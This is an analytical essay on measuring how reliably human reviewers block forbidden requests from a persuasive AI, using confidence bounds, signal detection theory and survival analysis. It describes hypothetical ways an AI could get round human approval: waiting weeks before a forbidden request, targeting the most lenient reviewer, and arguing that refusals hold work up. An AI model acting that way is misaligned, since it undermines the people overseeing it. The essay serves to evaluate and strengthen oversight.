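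If the company tests both members and uses whichever bound is lower, it has two chances of being wrong, so its 95% confidence may really be only 90%. It should either choose whose bound to use before testing or calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence. For thirty trials without a failure, the second option raises the bound from 9.5% to 11.6%.

More seriously, the argument applies to how members behave on the committee. Unlike a program, a reviewer might relax knowing that a colleague will also check the request. If two people each fail 5% of the time alone but 20% of the time when they share responsibility, and they fail on the same requests, the committee fails four times as often as either person alone. The individual trials must therefore use requests that the reviewer expects someone else to check too.

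When several reviewers have separately faced the same attacks, the company can roughly estimate how often two of them fail together by counting pairs. Six reviewers make 15 pairs, so five attacks give 75 combinations of a pair and an attack. Suppose two of the thirty trials ended in wrongful approvals. If both happened on the same attack, one of the 75 combinations was a joint failure, and the estimated joint failure rate is 1.3%. If they happened on different attacks, the estimate is zero. Squaring the average failure rate of 6.7% gives 0.44% in either case. Two failures are far too few for a reliable estimate, but recording which attack caused each one requires no extra trials and preserves information about joint failures that the total leaves out.

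If no approver fails, counting pairs doesn't help. Five attacks drawn at random can't rule out that 45% of the attacks in the pool persuade everybody, and against those attacks a committee of any size fails as often as one person.

Some outside knowledge about the attacks can lower the bound. Bishop and Strigini study this problem for pairs of programs in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*. A simple version works for reviewers too. If q, the share of the pool that an attack persuades, never exceeds M, the average of q² is at most M times the average of q. With an average failure rate of 5% and a maximum of 30%, two reviewers who don't communicate would fail together at most 1.5% of the time. The company would need good evidence for the 30% maximum, which a handful of attacks can't provide.

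### Staging the first approval

Most committee trials tell us little about the second reviewer's reaction to a first approval, because the first reviewer usually refuses. A test team can get round this by staging the first approval. It shows the second reviewer a forbidden request that a colleague appears to have approved already, and records what happens. The joint failure rate is then

first reviewer's failure rate × second reviewer's failure rate after a first approval

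Suppose the company runs thirty ordinary trials on first reviewers and thirty trials on second reviewers who are shown a staged approval, and nobody fails. If the trials are independent, the upper bound on each failure rate is 11.6% at 97.5% confidence. Multiplying the two bounds gives an upper bound of 1.3% on the joint failure rate, at 95% confidence. Using the same sixty reviewer decisions for thirty complete committee trials would give a bound of 9.5%, and reaching 1.3% that way would take 223 committee trials.

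The saving depends on staged approvals resembling real ones, but real first approvals happen mostly on strong attacks. If the team attaches a staged approval to a randomly chosen attack, the second reviewer faces an attack of average strength. The test then measures how much the second reviewer defers to the first, but misses the effect of both seeing the same argument. With the phishing lures, and with reviewers who ignore each other's decisions, it would measure a second failure rate of 12.6% when the true rate is 20%. Multiplying the first and second failure rates would then give 1.6%, the same figure as assuming independence, which the test was supposed to replace.

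To capture both effects, the team would have to choose attacks in proportion to how often they fool first reviewers. An attack that fools 30% of them should appear ten times as often as one that fools 3%. After a clean test, the company does not know these rates. It could estimate them from a larger group of stand-ins, such as employees in similar jobs, or use only the attacks it believes to be strongest and accept a pessimistic result.

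A staged approval is also usually just a name on a form. A reviewer whom the AI has really persuaded might add a comment repeating its argument, or defend the decision when the second reviewer phones to ask about it. The team can have the first reviewer do this from a script, but someone acting persuaded may be less convincing than someone who is. A script also doesn't reproduce conditions that affect both reviewers at once, such as a Friday evening or an emergency in which everyone wants the request to go through.

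The order of the reviewers matters too. Two of Knight and Leveson's programs contained the same geometrical mistake, which made one fail 231 times and the other 37 times. The first program also failed in all 37 of those cases, but they made up only 16% of its own failures. Deference can also make order matter among people. A junior reviewer may sign whatever a department head has approved, while the department head still checks the junior's approvals. The company would have to test both orders, or always use the same order and test only that one.

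Finally, the test can change the behavior it measures. Once reviewers learn in the debriefing that some approvals by colleagues are fake, they may trust real ones less. That would probably make the committee safer for a while. But later trials would be measuring reviewers who are wary of each other's approvals, and the bound would no longer apply once that wariness wore off.

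## Approval rates and what they leave out

The calculations so far have counted one kind of mistake, approving a forbidden request. Companies often have a different figure, the share of all requests that people approve, because their systems record it automatically. According to Anthropic, users of its programming assistant, Claude Code, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those prompts probably asked for something harmless, so this approval rate can't be read as a failure rate.

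Suppose 1% of prompts are dangerous. A careful user who refuses all of those and 2% of the harmless ones approves 97% of prompts overall. A user who refuses 3% of prompts at random has the same overall approval rate but approves 97% of the dangerous ones. Their overall approval rates therefore don't show which user catches the dangerous prompts.

Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Users may have become less careful since then, or Claude may have asked for fewer questionable things. The mix of prompts may also have changed, because about half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some commands in advance. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do push back on some things, but people can reject a plan just because they would do the job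 differently.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

To measure how often people approve dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

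Of the 1,053 testers, 910 approved the command, a failure rate of 86.4%, with a 95% interval of about 84% to 88%. The other 143 refused. Each tester made only one of these decisions, so the interval needs no correction for repeated trials on the same person. However, it does not account for variation between commands, and Anthropic does not say how many different ones it used.

Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, its automatic classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers tended to miss the same commands as auto mode. They caught six of the 116 it missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Adding a tester as a second check would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110.

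The size of the sample does not remove several limits on what the 86% means.

- No one tried to persuade the testers. The figure describes people who overlook or misjudge a dangerous command, and says nothing about how much an AI's arguments would add.
- The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They may have cared less about damage there than they would on their own projects. On the other hand, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that someone who uses an agent for their own work has to pursue a goal and supervise at the same time, which could make them less attentive.
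- One trial per person cannot show how testers differ. Perhaps 13.6% of them catch every dangerous command and the rest catch none, or perhaps each of them catches about one in seven.
- Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. That doesn't make the count wrong, but the company chose which comparisons to run and report.

The testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation, in which case the real failure rate would be even higher. *Are You Sure?* (2026) describes an experimental platform designed to avoid this effect by giving participants realistic tasks without alerting them to a security test. The testers' failure rate also rose as their sessions went on.

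Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users could choose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people tire of confirmation prompts but wants independent verification of the company's claims about hidden instructions.

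Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. That makes sense if a careful reviewer does much better than these testers, which may be true, but this study cannot show it.

### Supervising an assistant for a day

Ting Yan tested a slower kind of approval in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* One group of 34 people, none of them software professionals, allowed or refused each of 18 actions by an AI assistant during a simulated day of travel. The tasks required eleven of the actions, and the other seven were overreach (they went beyond anything the user had asked for).

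The group approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40.3%. If the decisions were independent, the 95% interval would be about 34% to 47%. But each person made seven decisions, and someone who approves one overreaching action is likely to approve others. Yan gives no interval for this rate, but Yan's intervals for differences between groups do account for repeated decisions by the same person. Their width implies a design effect of about 1.9, or an intraclass correlation of about 0.15. This reduces the effective number of decisions to about 125 and widens the interval to roughly 32% to 49%.

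That interval applies only to these seven actions. Thirty people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce the trip publicly. The other five actions, which included reading private messages and buying a lounge pass, each got 11 or 12 approvals. If we treat the seven actions as a random sample of all the ways an assistant might overreach, the standard error rises from about 4 points to about 9. Leaving out the airport call lowers the approval rate from 40% to 32%.

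Approving the airport call was also not clearly a failure. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would welcome it, and participants were told in the instructions that there were no right or wrong answers. Some of the 96 approvals were probably what the person wanted. Another group in the study provides a stricter measure. Its members had said beforehand which kinds of action the assistant should never take, and they later approved 24 of the 56 such actions put to them.

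The study also recorded how often people made the opposite mistake of refusing an action they had been asked to let the assistant take. The 34 people approved 94.1% of these required actions, so despite their 40% failure rate, they did distinguish between the two kinds of action, though imperfectly.

### Checking that finds nothing

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) show in *Looks Fine to Me* that monitoring whether reviewers open the logs, run tests and ask questions guarantees little, though a company might hope to use it instead of staged attacks. They gave 36 people six Python programming tasks each to complete with an AI agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the compulsory tests did not detect. The instructions had warned that passing those tests did not prove the code correct.

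Of 71 such tasks with a usable outcome, participants fixed the defect in 28 and handed in faulty code in 43. They had rarely skipped checking. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
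| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the two remaining defects without going through all of these stages.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund was certain to expose the mistake, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not have exposed it, yet an activity log might record all three as checks.

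Asking people how sure they were would not have helped much either, since participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The agent was not trying to hide the defects or argue for its code, but a persuasive AI could do both, for instance by suggesting a test that the code would pass.

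### A reviewer who refuses everything

The company has to count wrongful approvals, because approvers' activity is a poor substitute for that count. But a low count can also mislead. Someone who refuses 95% of all requests without reading them would approve only about 5% of the bad ones, but would also stop nearly all of the company's work.

Automated reviewers face the same trade-off. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that the first stage of its classifier missed 6.6% of a set of real harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A second stage, which reconsidered the actions the first had blocked, cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Someone who saw only the miss rates would conclude that the second stage had made the classifier worse.

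Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) therefore report both kinds of error in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their study, 80 volunteers judged requests from an AI agent, half of which were forbidden. In one example, a user says the company's auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file that looks harmless but contains the raw invoices. Each volunteer made twelve decisions using one of four approval screens, with twenty volunteers assigned to each screen.

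| Approval screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| Adds the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% |
| Adds the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% |

Wrongful approvals fell by more than half from the first screen to the last, while false refusals rose by about two thirds. The better screens may have helped reviewers see which requests were forbidden, or they may just have made reviewers more suspicious of every request. Telling these explanations apart requires a model of how reviewers decide.

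### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory provides such a model. David Green and John Swets set it out in a 1966 textbook, which recent papers such as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) still cite. In this model, each request leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion, which we can put on a numerical scale. Suspicion follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for legitimate requests, and a bell curve of the same width but a higher average for forbidden ones. The distance between the two averages is the reviewer's sensitivity, usually written d′ ("d prime").

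The reviewer refuses any request whose suspicion is above some threshold. If the curves overlap, no threshold avoids every mistake. Lowering the threshold reduces wrongful approvals but increases false refusals, and raising it does the opposite. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell the two kinds of request apart.

Suppose reviewer A has a sensitivity of 2 and a low threshold, and reviewer B has a sensitivity of 3 and a high one.

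| Reviewer | Sensitivity | Threshold | Wrongful approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.36 | 5% | 36% |
| B | 3 | 2.16 | 20% | 1.5% |
| B, using A's threshold | 3 | 0.36 | 0.4% | 36% |
| B, made as safe as A | 3 | 1.36 | 5% | 9% |

B is much better than A at recognising forbidden requests but refuses too rarely, so a test that counted only wrongful approvals would rank A well above B. Telling B to be stricter could make B as safe as A, with a quarter of A's false refusals. A needs better training or better evidence, because telling A to be more relaxed would bring back the wrongful approvals.

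We can estimate sensitivity by working backwards from the two observed rates:

d′ = z(share of forbidden requests refused) − z(share of legitimate requests refused)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is 1.64. For Hossain and colleagues' first screen, the formula gives z(45.0%) − z(8.3%) = −0.13 + 1.38, or about 1.26. For the last screen it gives 1.77, so people got better at telling the requests apart. Their threshold for refusing also fell, from 1.38 to 1.07. If only the threshold had changed, wrongful approvals would have dropped from 55% to about 43%, rather than to 24%. Greater readiness to refuse therefore accounts for roughly 12 of the 31 points, and better discrimination for the rest. These figures are rough because the calculation pools twenty people on each screen and treats all the requests as equally difficult.

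*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues against judging AI decision aids by accuracy alone, because two designs can produce equally accurate decisions yet lead people to demand different amounts of evidence. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) adds that how readily people should accept advice depends on the adviser. When an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, a general tendency to accept its advice improves the results. That tendency is sensible with an honest and competent AI, but an AI trying to get a harmful request approved could exploit it.

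An AI can also persuade in two ways that look identical if we count only wrongful approvals. It can make one forbidden request look legitimate, which lowers the reviewer's sensitivity. Or it can convince the reviewer that refusals are holding everyone up, which raises the threshold for refusing any request. In the second case, false refusals should fall as well, but the company can notice this only if it also records decisions on legitimate requests.

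Anthropic gives no false refusal rate for its 1,053 testers. Their sensitivity was about 0.8 if they refused 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code's users do, but zero if they refused 13.6%, in which case their 143 catches were due to chance.

The six-reviewer example has the same gap, since we know only that the reviewers refused thirty forbidden requests. The formula gives infinite sensitivity for a perfect record, so the company should use the upper bound on the failure rate instead. That bound is 9.5%, so the sensitivity is at least 2.6 if the reviewers refuse 10% of ordinary requests. Ordinary work provides plenty of requests for measuring false refusals, if someone checks afterwards which were legitimate.

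### The same request without the persuasion

Counting both errors still doesn't show whether persuasion caused the wrongful approvals. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands without any persuasion. If a company tested similar people against a persuasive AI and found the same rate, it might spend money teaching them to resist manipulation when the real problem was that they didn't read the prompts.

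The remedy is a control arm, in which reviewers receive the same forbidden request without the persuasion. The team randomly assigns each reviewer one version of the request, because a reviewer who saw both would recognise the second. The difference between the two groups' failure rates estimates the effect of the persuasion. It also helps if the AI argues for some legitimate requests, since reviewers could otherwise learn that any request with an argument attached is a trap.

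The control condition determines what the comparison measures. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion with an unrelated chat, so they measured the whole effect of a persuasive conversation. Akbulut and colleagues compared it with information cards, so they measured how much talking to the model added to reading. For reviewers, the natural control is a plain request with the facts the job normally provides. If that request omits facts that the AI mentions in its arguments, the comparison mixes the effects of persuasion and information.

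Control arms are expensive because a difference between two small groups is very uncertain. Suppose the company runs thirty trials with persuasion and thirty without, and finds three wrongful approvals in the first group and none in the second. Ten per cent against zero looks like a clear effect. But if persuasion made no difference, the three failures could have landed in either group. The chance that all three would land in the persuasion group is

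(30 × 29 × 28) / (60 × 59 × 58) = 0.12

They are equally likely to all land in the control group, so a split this lopsided in either direction has a probability of about 0.24. This is the p-value of Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts. The result is weak evidence of an effect, because chance alone would produce it almost a quarter of the time. It is also weak evidence against an effect, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +26 percentage points.

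With no failures in the control group, the persuasion group would need at least six failures to bring the p-value below the usual 0.05. If the true failure rates were 10% with persuasion and 0% without, a test of this size would produce six or more failures only 7% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 3%, the company would need nearly 200 trials in each group. All these figures assume independent trials.

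Even Hossain and colleagues' larger study did not settle its main comparison, which was between its last two screens. These showed the same facts in different arrangements. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 forbidden requests with the earlier arrangement and 29 of 120 with the new one. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the new arrangement lowered wrongful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8.

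A small control arm can still detect large problems. If reviewers approve 15 of 30 forbidden requests without any persuasion, the company learns that they are not checking properly and can deal with that before paying for a test of persuasion.

### When the failure rate is the right measure

The average failure rate on forbidden requests is what a company needs when it handles many similar requests, assigns them to reviewers at random and can lose only a limited amount on each mistake. The expected loss is then

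number of forbidden requests × failure rate × loss per wrongful approval

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle customer complaints. Refunds are capped at £200, and a person must approve each one. Out of 5,000 refund requests a year, 100 break the rules. If reviewers wrongly approve 5% of those, about five bad refunds go through, costing up to £1,000 in total. The system picks the reviewer at random, so the AI cannot choose the most lenient one. A reviewer who fails more often than the others raises the average failure rate but cannot cause a disaster.

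The shop should also estimate the cost of false refusals. Reviewer A from the earlier example would let through about £1,000 in bad refunds and turn away about 1,760 honest customers, while Reviewer B would let through £4,000 and turn away about 75. If each false refusal costs the shop more than about £1.80 in staff time and lost goodwill, B is the better choice despite failing four times as often.

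The calculation does not hold if any of the three conditions fails. If the AI can choose its reviewer, the average over the pool understates the risk. If the same AI sends one person a series of requests, the later ones may be more dangerous than the first. The loss from copying the whole customer database to an outside server has no convenient upper limit, and a single approval is enough to cause it, so an average over many requests offers little reassurance.

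## Time to capture

An AI that works with the same reviewer for weeks can make reasonable requests for a month, learn which explanations the reviewer accepts, and only then ask for the forbidden action. A trial that ends in a pass or fail after one conversation can't show how the reviewer would have answered a month later. Failures accumulate with repeated exposure even without a conversation. In the hospital phishing trial, 9.7% of employees had clicked after one month and 56% after eight.

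Time to capture is the amount of contact, in minutes, messages or requests, before a reviewer's first wrongful approval. It can be calculated with survival analysis, the methods medical researchers use to study the time until a patient dies or relapses. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the basics with data on cancer patients.

### Hazard, survival and censoring

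The hazard is the chance that a reviewer who has not yet failed will fail now. Suppose 100 reviewers start work with an AI, ten fail in the first hour, and nine of the remaining 90 fail in the second. Fewer reviewers failed in the second hour, but the hazard was 10% in both. The survival curve shows the share who have not yet failed, here 90% after one hour and 81% after two.

When time is treated as continuous, the hazard is a rate. At a hazard of 0.25 per hour, a reviewer who has not yet failed has about a 0.4% chance of failing in the next minute.

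Most trials end before the reviewer fails. If a reviewer has refused everything for ten hours when the test stops, we know only that their time to capture is longer than ten hours. Statisticians call this censoring. Treating that reviewer as someone who would never fail makes the estimated failure rate too low, and leaving them out makes it too high.

Clark and colleagues also stress that researchers should state what the event is and when observation starts. A company could measure time from the start of the test or from the reviewer's first contact with the AI. If the reviewer had already worked with the AI for six months before the test, these starting points would be six months apart.

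### A curve for six reviewers

Suppose a company follows six reviewers for up to ten hours of contact each, and two of them fail.

| Reviewer | Hours of contact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Wrongful approval |
| B | 4 | Moved to another job |
| C | 6 | Wrongful approval |
| D, E and F | 10 each | Test ended without a failure |

The usual estimate of the survival curve comes from Kaplan and Meier (1958). The curve starts at 100% and drops only when a reviewer fails. At each failure, we multiply the curve's value by the share of reviewers still under observation who did not fail.

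- At three hours, one of six reviewers fails, so the curve drops to 5/6, or 83%.
- At four hours, B leaves. The curve stays at 83%, but only four reviewers remain.
- At six hours, one of those four fails, so the curve drops to 5/6 × 3/4, or 62.5%.

The company therefore estimates that 37.5% of reviewers would fail within ten hours. Treating B as a success would give 2/6, or 33%, and leaving B out would give 2/5, or 40%. With the Kaplan-Meier method, the company can count B's four hours without a failure and doesn't have to guess what B would have done later.

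With so few people, the estimate is very uncertain. A standard 95% interval for the share who last ten hours runs from about 14% to 89%. The company can't estimate the median time to capture, because the curve never falls to 50%. It could instead report the restricted mean survival time, which is the area under the curve up to ten hours, or the average time a reviewer lasts within that limit. Here that is 3 × 1 + 3 × 0.833 + 4 × 0.625, or 8.0 hours. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this measure for AI agents observed for up to 20 steps.

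The method assumes that B was as likely to fail later as the reviewers who stayed. That is plausible if B left for a promotion, but not if B asked to leave because the AI's persistence was wearing them down. Half of the six reviewers would have failed within ten hours if B had failed soon after leaving, compared with a third if B had lasted past ten hours. With only six reviewers, one unexplained departure can change the result that much, so the team should record why people leave.

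### When nobody fails

If the hazard is constant, a reviewer lasts t hours with probability e^(−hazard × t). For several reviewers with T hours of contact between them, the chance of no failures is e^(−hazard × T). Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound

hazard = −log(0.05) / T ≈ 3/T

This is the rule of three with hours in place of trials. If six reviewers each spend two hours with the AI and none fails, they have 12 hours of contact in total, so the upper bound on the hazard is 3/12, or 0.25 per hour. The mean time to capture is 1 divided by the hazard, so it is at least four hours. If the six have different constant hazards, 0.25 is the bound on their average hazard, and their mean time to capture is still at least four hours.

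At 0.25 failures an hour, or one every four hours on average, 86% of reviewers would fail within an eight-hour day. To show that no more than 1% fail within 40 hours of contact, the company would need about 11,900 hours without a failure. That is nearly 2,000 hours from each of the six reviewers, or roughly a working year.

The bound also depends heavily on the assumption that the hazard is constant. The same 12 hours could come from testing one reviewer for 12 hours or 720 reviewers for one minute each. The formula gives 0.25 an hour either way, but one-minute conversations don't show how people behave after a day of argument. If the hazard can change over time, the six-reviewer test provides no information about the third hour. A pool of reviewers who all resist for two hours and give in ten minutes later would pass every time.

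Even without assuming a constant hazard, the test puts an upper bound of 39% on the share of reviewers who would fail within two hours, provided the company drew the six at random from a larger pool. This is the same bound as for six people tested once each. The assumption is needed only to extend the result to longer periods.

Researchers can let the hazard vary if they have enough failures. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* fits a separate baseline hazard for each step. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) predicts when an AI model under repeated pressure will first give a wrong answer, partly from how the conversation has drifted. Two failures among six reviewers are too few to fit a model with twenty separate values.

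### What changes the hazard

A reviewer should become easier to persuade as they get tired or come to trust the AI, and harder to persuade after catching it in a lie. The AI also learns about the reviewer, which raises the hazard unless the reviewer learns faster.

The best available evidence for fatigue comes from an Anthropic test in which each paid tester saw one dangerous command during a coding session. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, so the failure rate rose from about 83% to about 95%.

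The early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the position of the command at random. Careless testers approve prompts faster, so they may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. In that case, the late group would have refused less often even if nobody got tired. Differences in the commands are a less likely explanation, since the automatic classifier blocked about the same share of them early and late. The drop probably reflects some fatigue, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

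Evidence on growing trust is more indirect. Anthropic reports that the share of command-line users who have written a rule approving some commands in advance was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This may be because users trust the assistant more as they get to know it, but they may also be tired of prompts, or the mix of people using the product may have changed.

There is better evidence that people can become more resistant. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. On each question, a persuader in a chat window argued for an answer that the researchers had randomly chosen to be right or wrong. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, with 354 quiz takers in each group. Quiz takers earned money for correct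 answers, and human persuaders for successful persuasion.

When arguing for the wrong answer, Claude succeeded 45.7% of the time and the human persuaders succeeded 35.4% of the time. Across arguments for both right and wrong answers, Claude started the quiz about 13 percentage points ahead of the humans, but its lead shrank by about one point per question, which would leave it about four points ahead on the tenth. DeepSeek v3, tested in a second experiment, started about seven points ahead and had lost almost all of that lead by the end. The human persuaders did not become less effective as the quiz went on.

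The decline occurred mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. Its success in doing so fell by 1.58 points per question, while its success in arguing for right answers did not fall significantly. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers' compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after they had seen through a false argument, meaning that they remained at least 80% confident in the right answer. Some of this drop may be because people who see through one argument are also good at seeing through others, but compliance did not drop similarly after people saw through a human persuader.

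A reviewer might get fewer chances to learn from deception than the quiz participants did. About half of Claude's arguments in the quiz were false, whereas an AI seeking one forbidden approval can be honest in every earlier request. A long record of good advice would then give the reviewer reasons to trust the AI. The quiz therefore supports the idea that exposed deception lowers the hazard, but not that long contact does.

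Newer models may also hold people's attention and trust for longer. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), five models argued over six turns, and the stronger models gained more from the longer conversation, while smaller ones sometimes repeated themselves. An AI judge scored these conversations, so the result may not apply to human decisions. Still, it suggests that the decline Liu and colleagues found may not hold for newer models. They tested older models, whose rhetoric another AI rated as more repetitive than people's.

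Reviewers may also grow suspicious of the test, which would make the hazard lower late in the test than late in an ordinary month.

### When the pool's hazard falls but nobody improves

Reviewers' hazard can fall over time even when no individual changes, because the people who are easiest to persuade fail first and drop out of the calculation. A company that sees a steady fall therefore can't conclude from it alone that experience has made its reviewers more resistant.

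Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, illustrate this with people released from prison, who are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free. Suppose 80% have a constant hazard of 0.06 and 20% have a constant hazard of 0.01. The hazard for the whole group starts at 0.05. After 50 units of time, it has fallen to about 0.022, because most of the high-risk people have reoffended and the low-risk people make up three quarters of those who remain.

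The beta-geometric model describes the same effect when people's risks vary continuously. van Eekelen, Putter and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction*, use it for couples trying to conceive. Each couple has a fixed chance of success per cycle, and these chances follow a beta distribution. Couples with high chances tend to conceive early, so the average chance among the others falls. For reviewers, the average failure rate on the next attack, among those who have resisted s attacks, is

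μ / (1 + sθ)

Here μ is the average failure rate on the first attack, and θ = 1 / (a + b) measures how much reviewers differ, where a and b are the parameters of the beta distribution. For an average failure rate of 10% and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, a + b is 4 and θ is 0.25.

| Attacks resisted so far | Failure rate on the next attack | Share of the pool that has failed | Share that would have failed if all were alike |
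|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 31% | 41% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 43% | 65% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 54% | 88% |

The hazard falls by more than two thirds over ten attacks, although each reviewer is exactly as persuadable as before. If the company credits a training course for this and then hires new reviewers, they will start at 10% again. But the 10% figure would overstate the risk for its veterans. A reviewer who has resisted ten attacks has a 20% chance of failing at least once in the next ten, compared with 43% for a newcomer.

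Selection can also hide a real increase in risk. Vaupel and Yashin show that a group's hazard can rise more slowly than the hazard of any of its members, and can eventually fall even while the only people at risk become steadily more vulnerable. The hazard curve for a pool of reviewers can therefore be flat even if every reviewer is getting tired.

It also complicates comparisons between groups. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, give an example in which half the population has a hazard of 0.5 and the other half 0.1, and a treatment halves everyone's hazard. At first, the treated group's hazard is half that of the untreated group. By time 5 it is about 70%, even though the treatment still halves each person's hazard, because more of the vulnerable people in the treated group have survived and are still at risk. A company that gave half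 its reviewers a training course could see the same pattern and wrongly conclude that the training was wearing off. Bartlett and colleagues suggest comparing the share who have survived to a chosen time instead. In their example, 267 of 500 treated people and 173 of 500 untreated people survive to time 5.

*Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* explains that when each person can fail only once, selection and a real change in risk can look the same in the data. The quiz experiment avoided this problem because people who had been fooled went on to the next question, so the loss of easily persuaded people from the sample can't explain why Claude became less effective. A company can do the same by continuing to test reviewers after their first failure.

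### A slip or a lasting change

Calling a first wrongful approval "capture" suggests that the AI now controls the reviewer, but the approval may be an isolated slip. Suppose an AI makes 100 forbidden requests to a reviewer who has a 1% chance of failing on each. If failures are isolated slips, we expect one wrongful approval. If the first failure makes the reviewer approve everything afterwards, we expect about 37, even though the time to capture has the same distribution in both cases.

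An experiment on an AI model shows why first failures and lasting failures need separate measures. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o made a correct medical decision and then faced ten rounds of the same pressure. Simple disagreement changed its decision most often, in 22.7% of cases, but most of those changes were short-lived. Naming a specific wrong answer changed its decision less often, but the changes lasted longer and left the lowest final accuracy, 84.1%. Recording only the first failure would have made simple disagreement look like the most dangerous kind of pressure.

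The evidence suggests that AI persuasion affects people for longer than a momentary slip, but not permanently. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on political opinions remained a month later. The effect on behaviour may fade more completely. Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect of the earlier conversation when they gave participants in their charity experiment a new chance to donate about four and a half months later. But none of these participants was talking to the same AI every day in the meantime, as a reviewer might be. *Talk2AI* (2026) comes closer, with persuasive conversations between AI and 770 Italian adults over four sessions, though its participants were members of the public rather than reviewers.

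To distinguish a slip from a lasting change, the team has to keep testing after the first failure and postpone the debrief until the end, since explaining the first failure would probably prevent the next. A higher failure rate after a first failure doesn't by itself show a lasting change, because people who fail are more persuadable to begin with. *Left-censored recurrent event analysis in epidemiological studies* describes models for repeated events that include a separate term for each person's underlying risk, and some let the hazard change after each event. These models need far more data than six reviewers provide.

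The order of one reviewer's results provides a simpler check. Suppose a reviewer refuses the first two of five attacks and approves the last three. If the reviewer's failure rate never changed and the attacks came in random order, the three approvals and two refusals could fall in any of ten equally likely orders. Only one puts both refusals first, so the chance of seeing this pattern by luck is 10%. If two reviewers both showed it, the chance would be 1 in 100, which is much stronger evidence of a change. But fatigue could produce the same pattern.

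Random assignment can separate the effect of earlier persuasion from fatigue and differences between people. The team gives half the reviewers a persuasive attack and the other half an ordinary conversation of the same length. Later, everyone receives the same plain forbidden request. If the first group approves it more often, the earlier attack had a lasting effect. Sending that request from a different AI would show whether the reviewers had come to trust one system or had lowered their standards in general. With six reviewers, the test is barely usable, because even if all three in the first group approve and all three in the second refuse, chance alone would produce that split one time in twenty.

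Software can also let one careless approval cover many later actions, including ones the reviewer would have refused. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. After clicking "don't ask again", a reviewer may not see the next request of the same kind.

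## The worst-case reviewer, and matching the measure to the threat

An AI that works with a whole team for weeks can also learn which reviewer says yes most easily and save its forbidden request for that person. The company then needs to know the failure rate of its worst-case reviewer, the one in the pool who fails most often, and the pool's average matters little.

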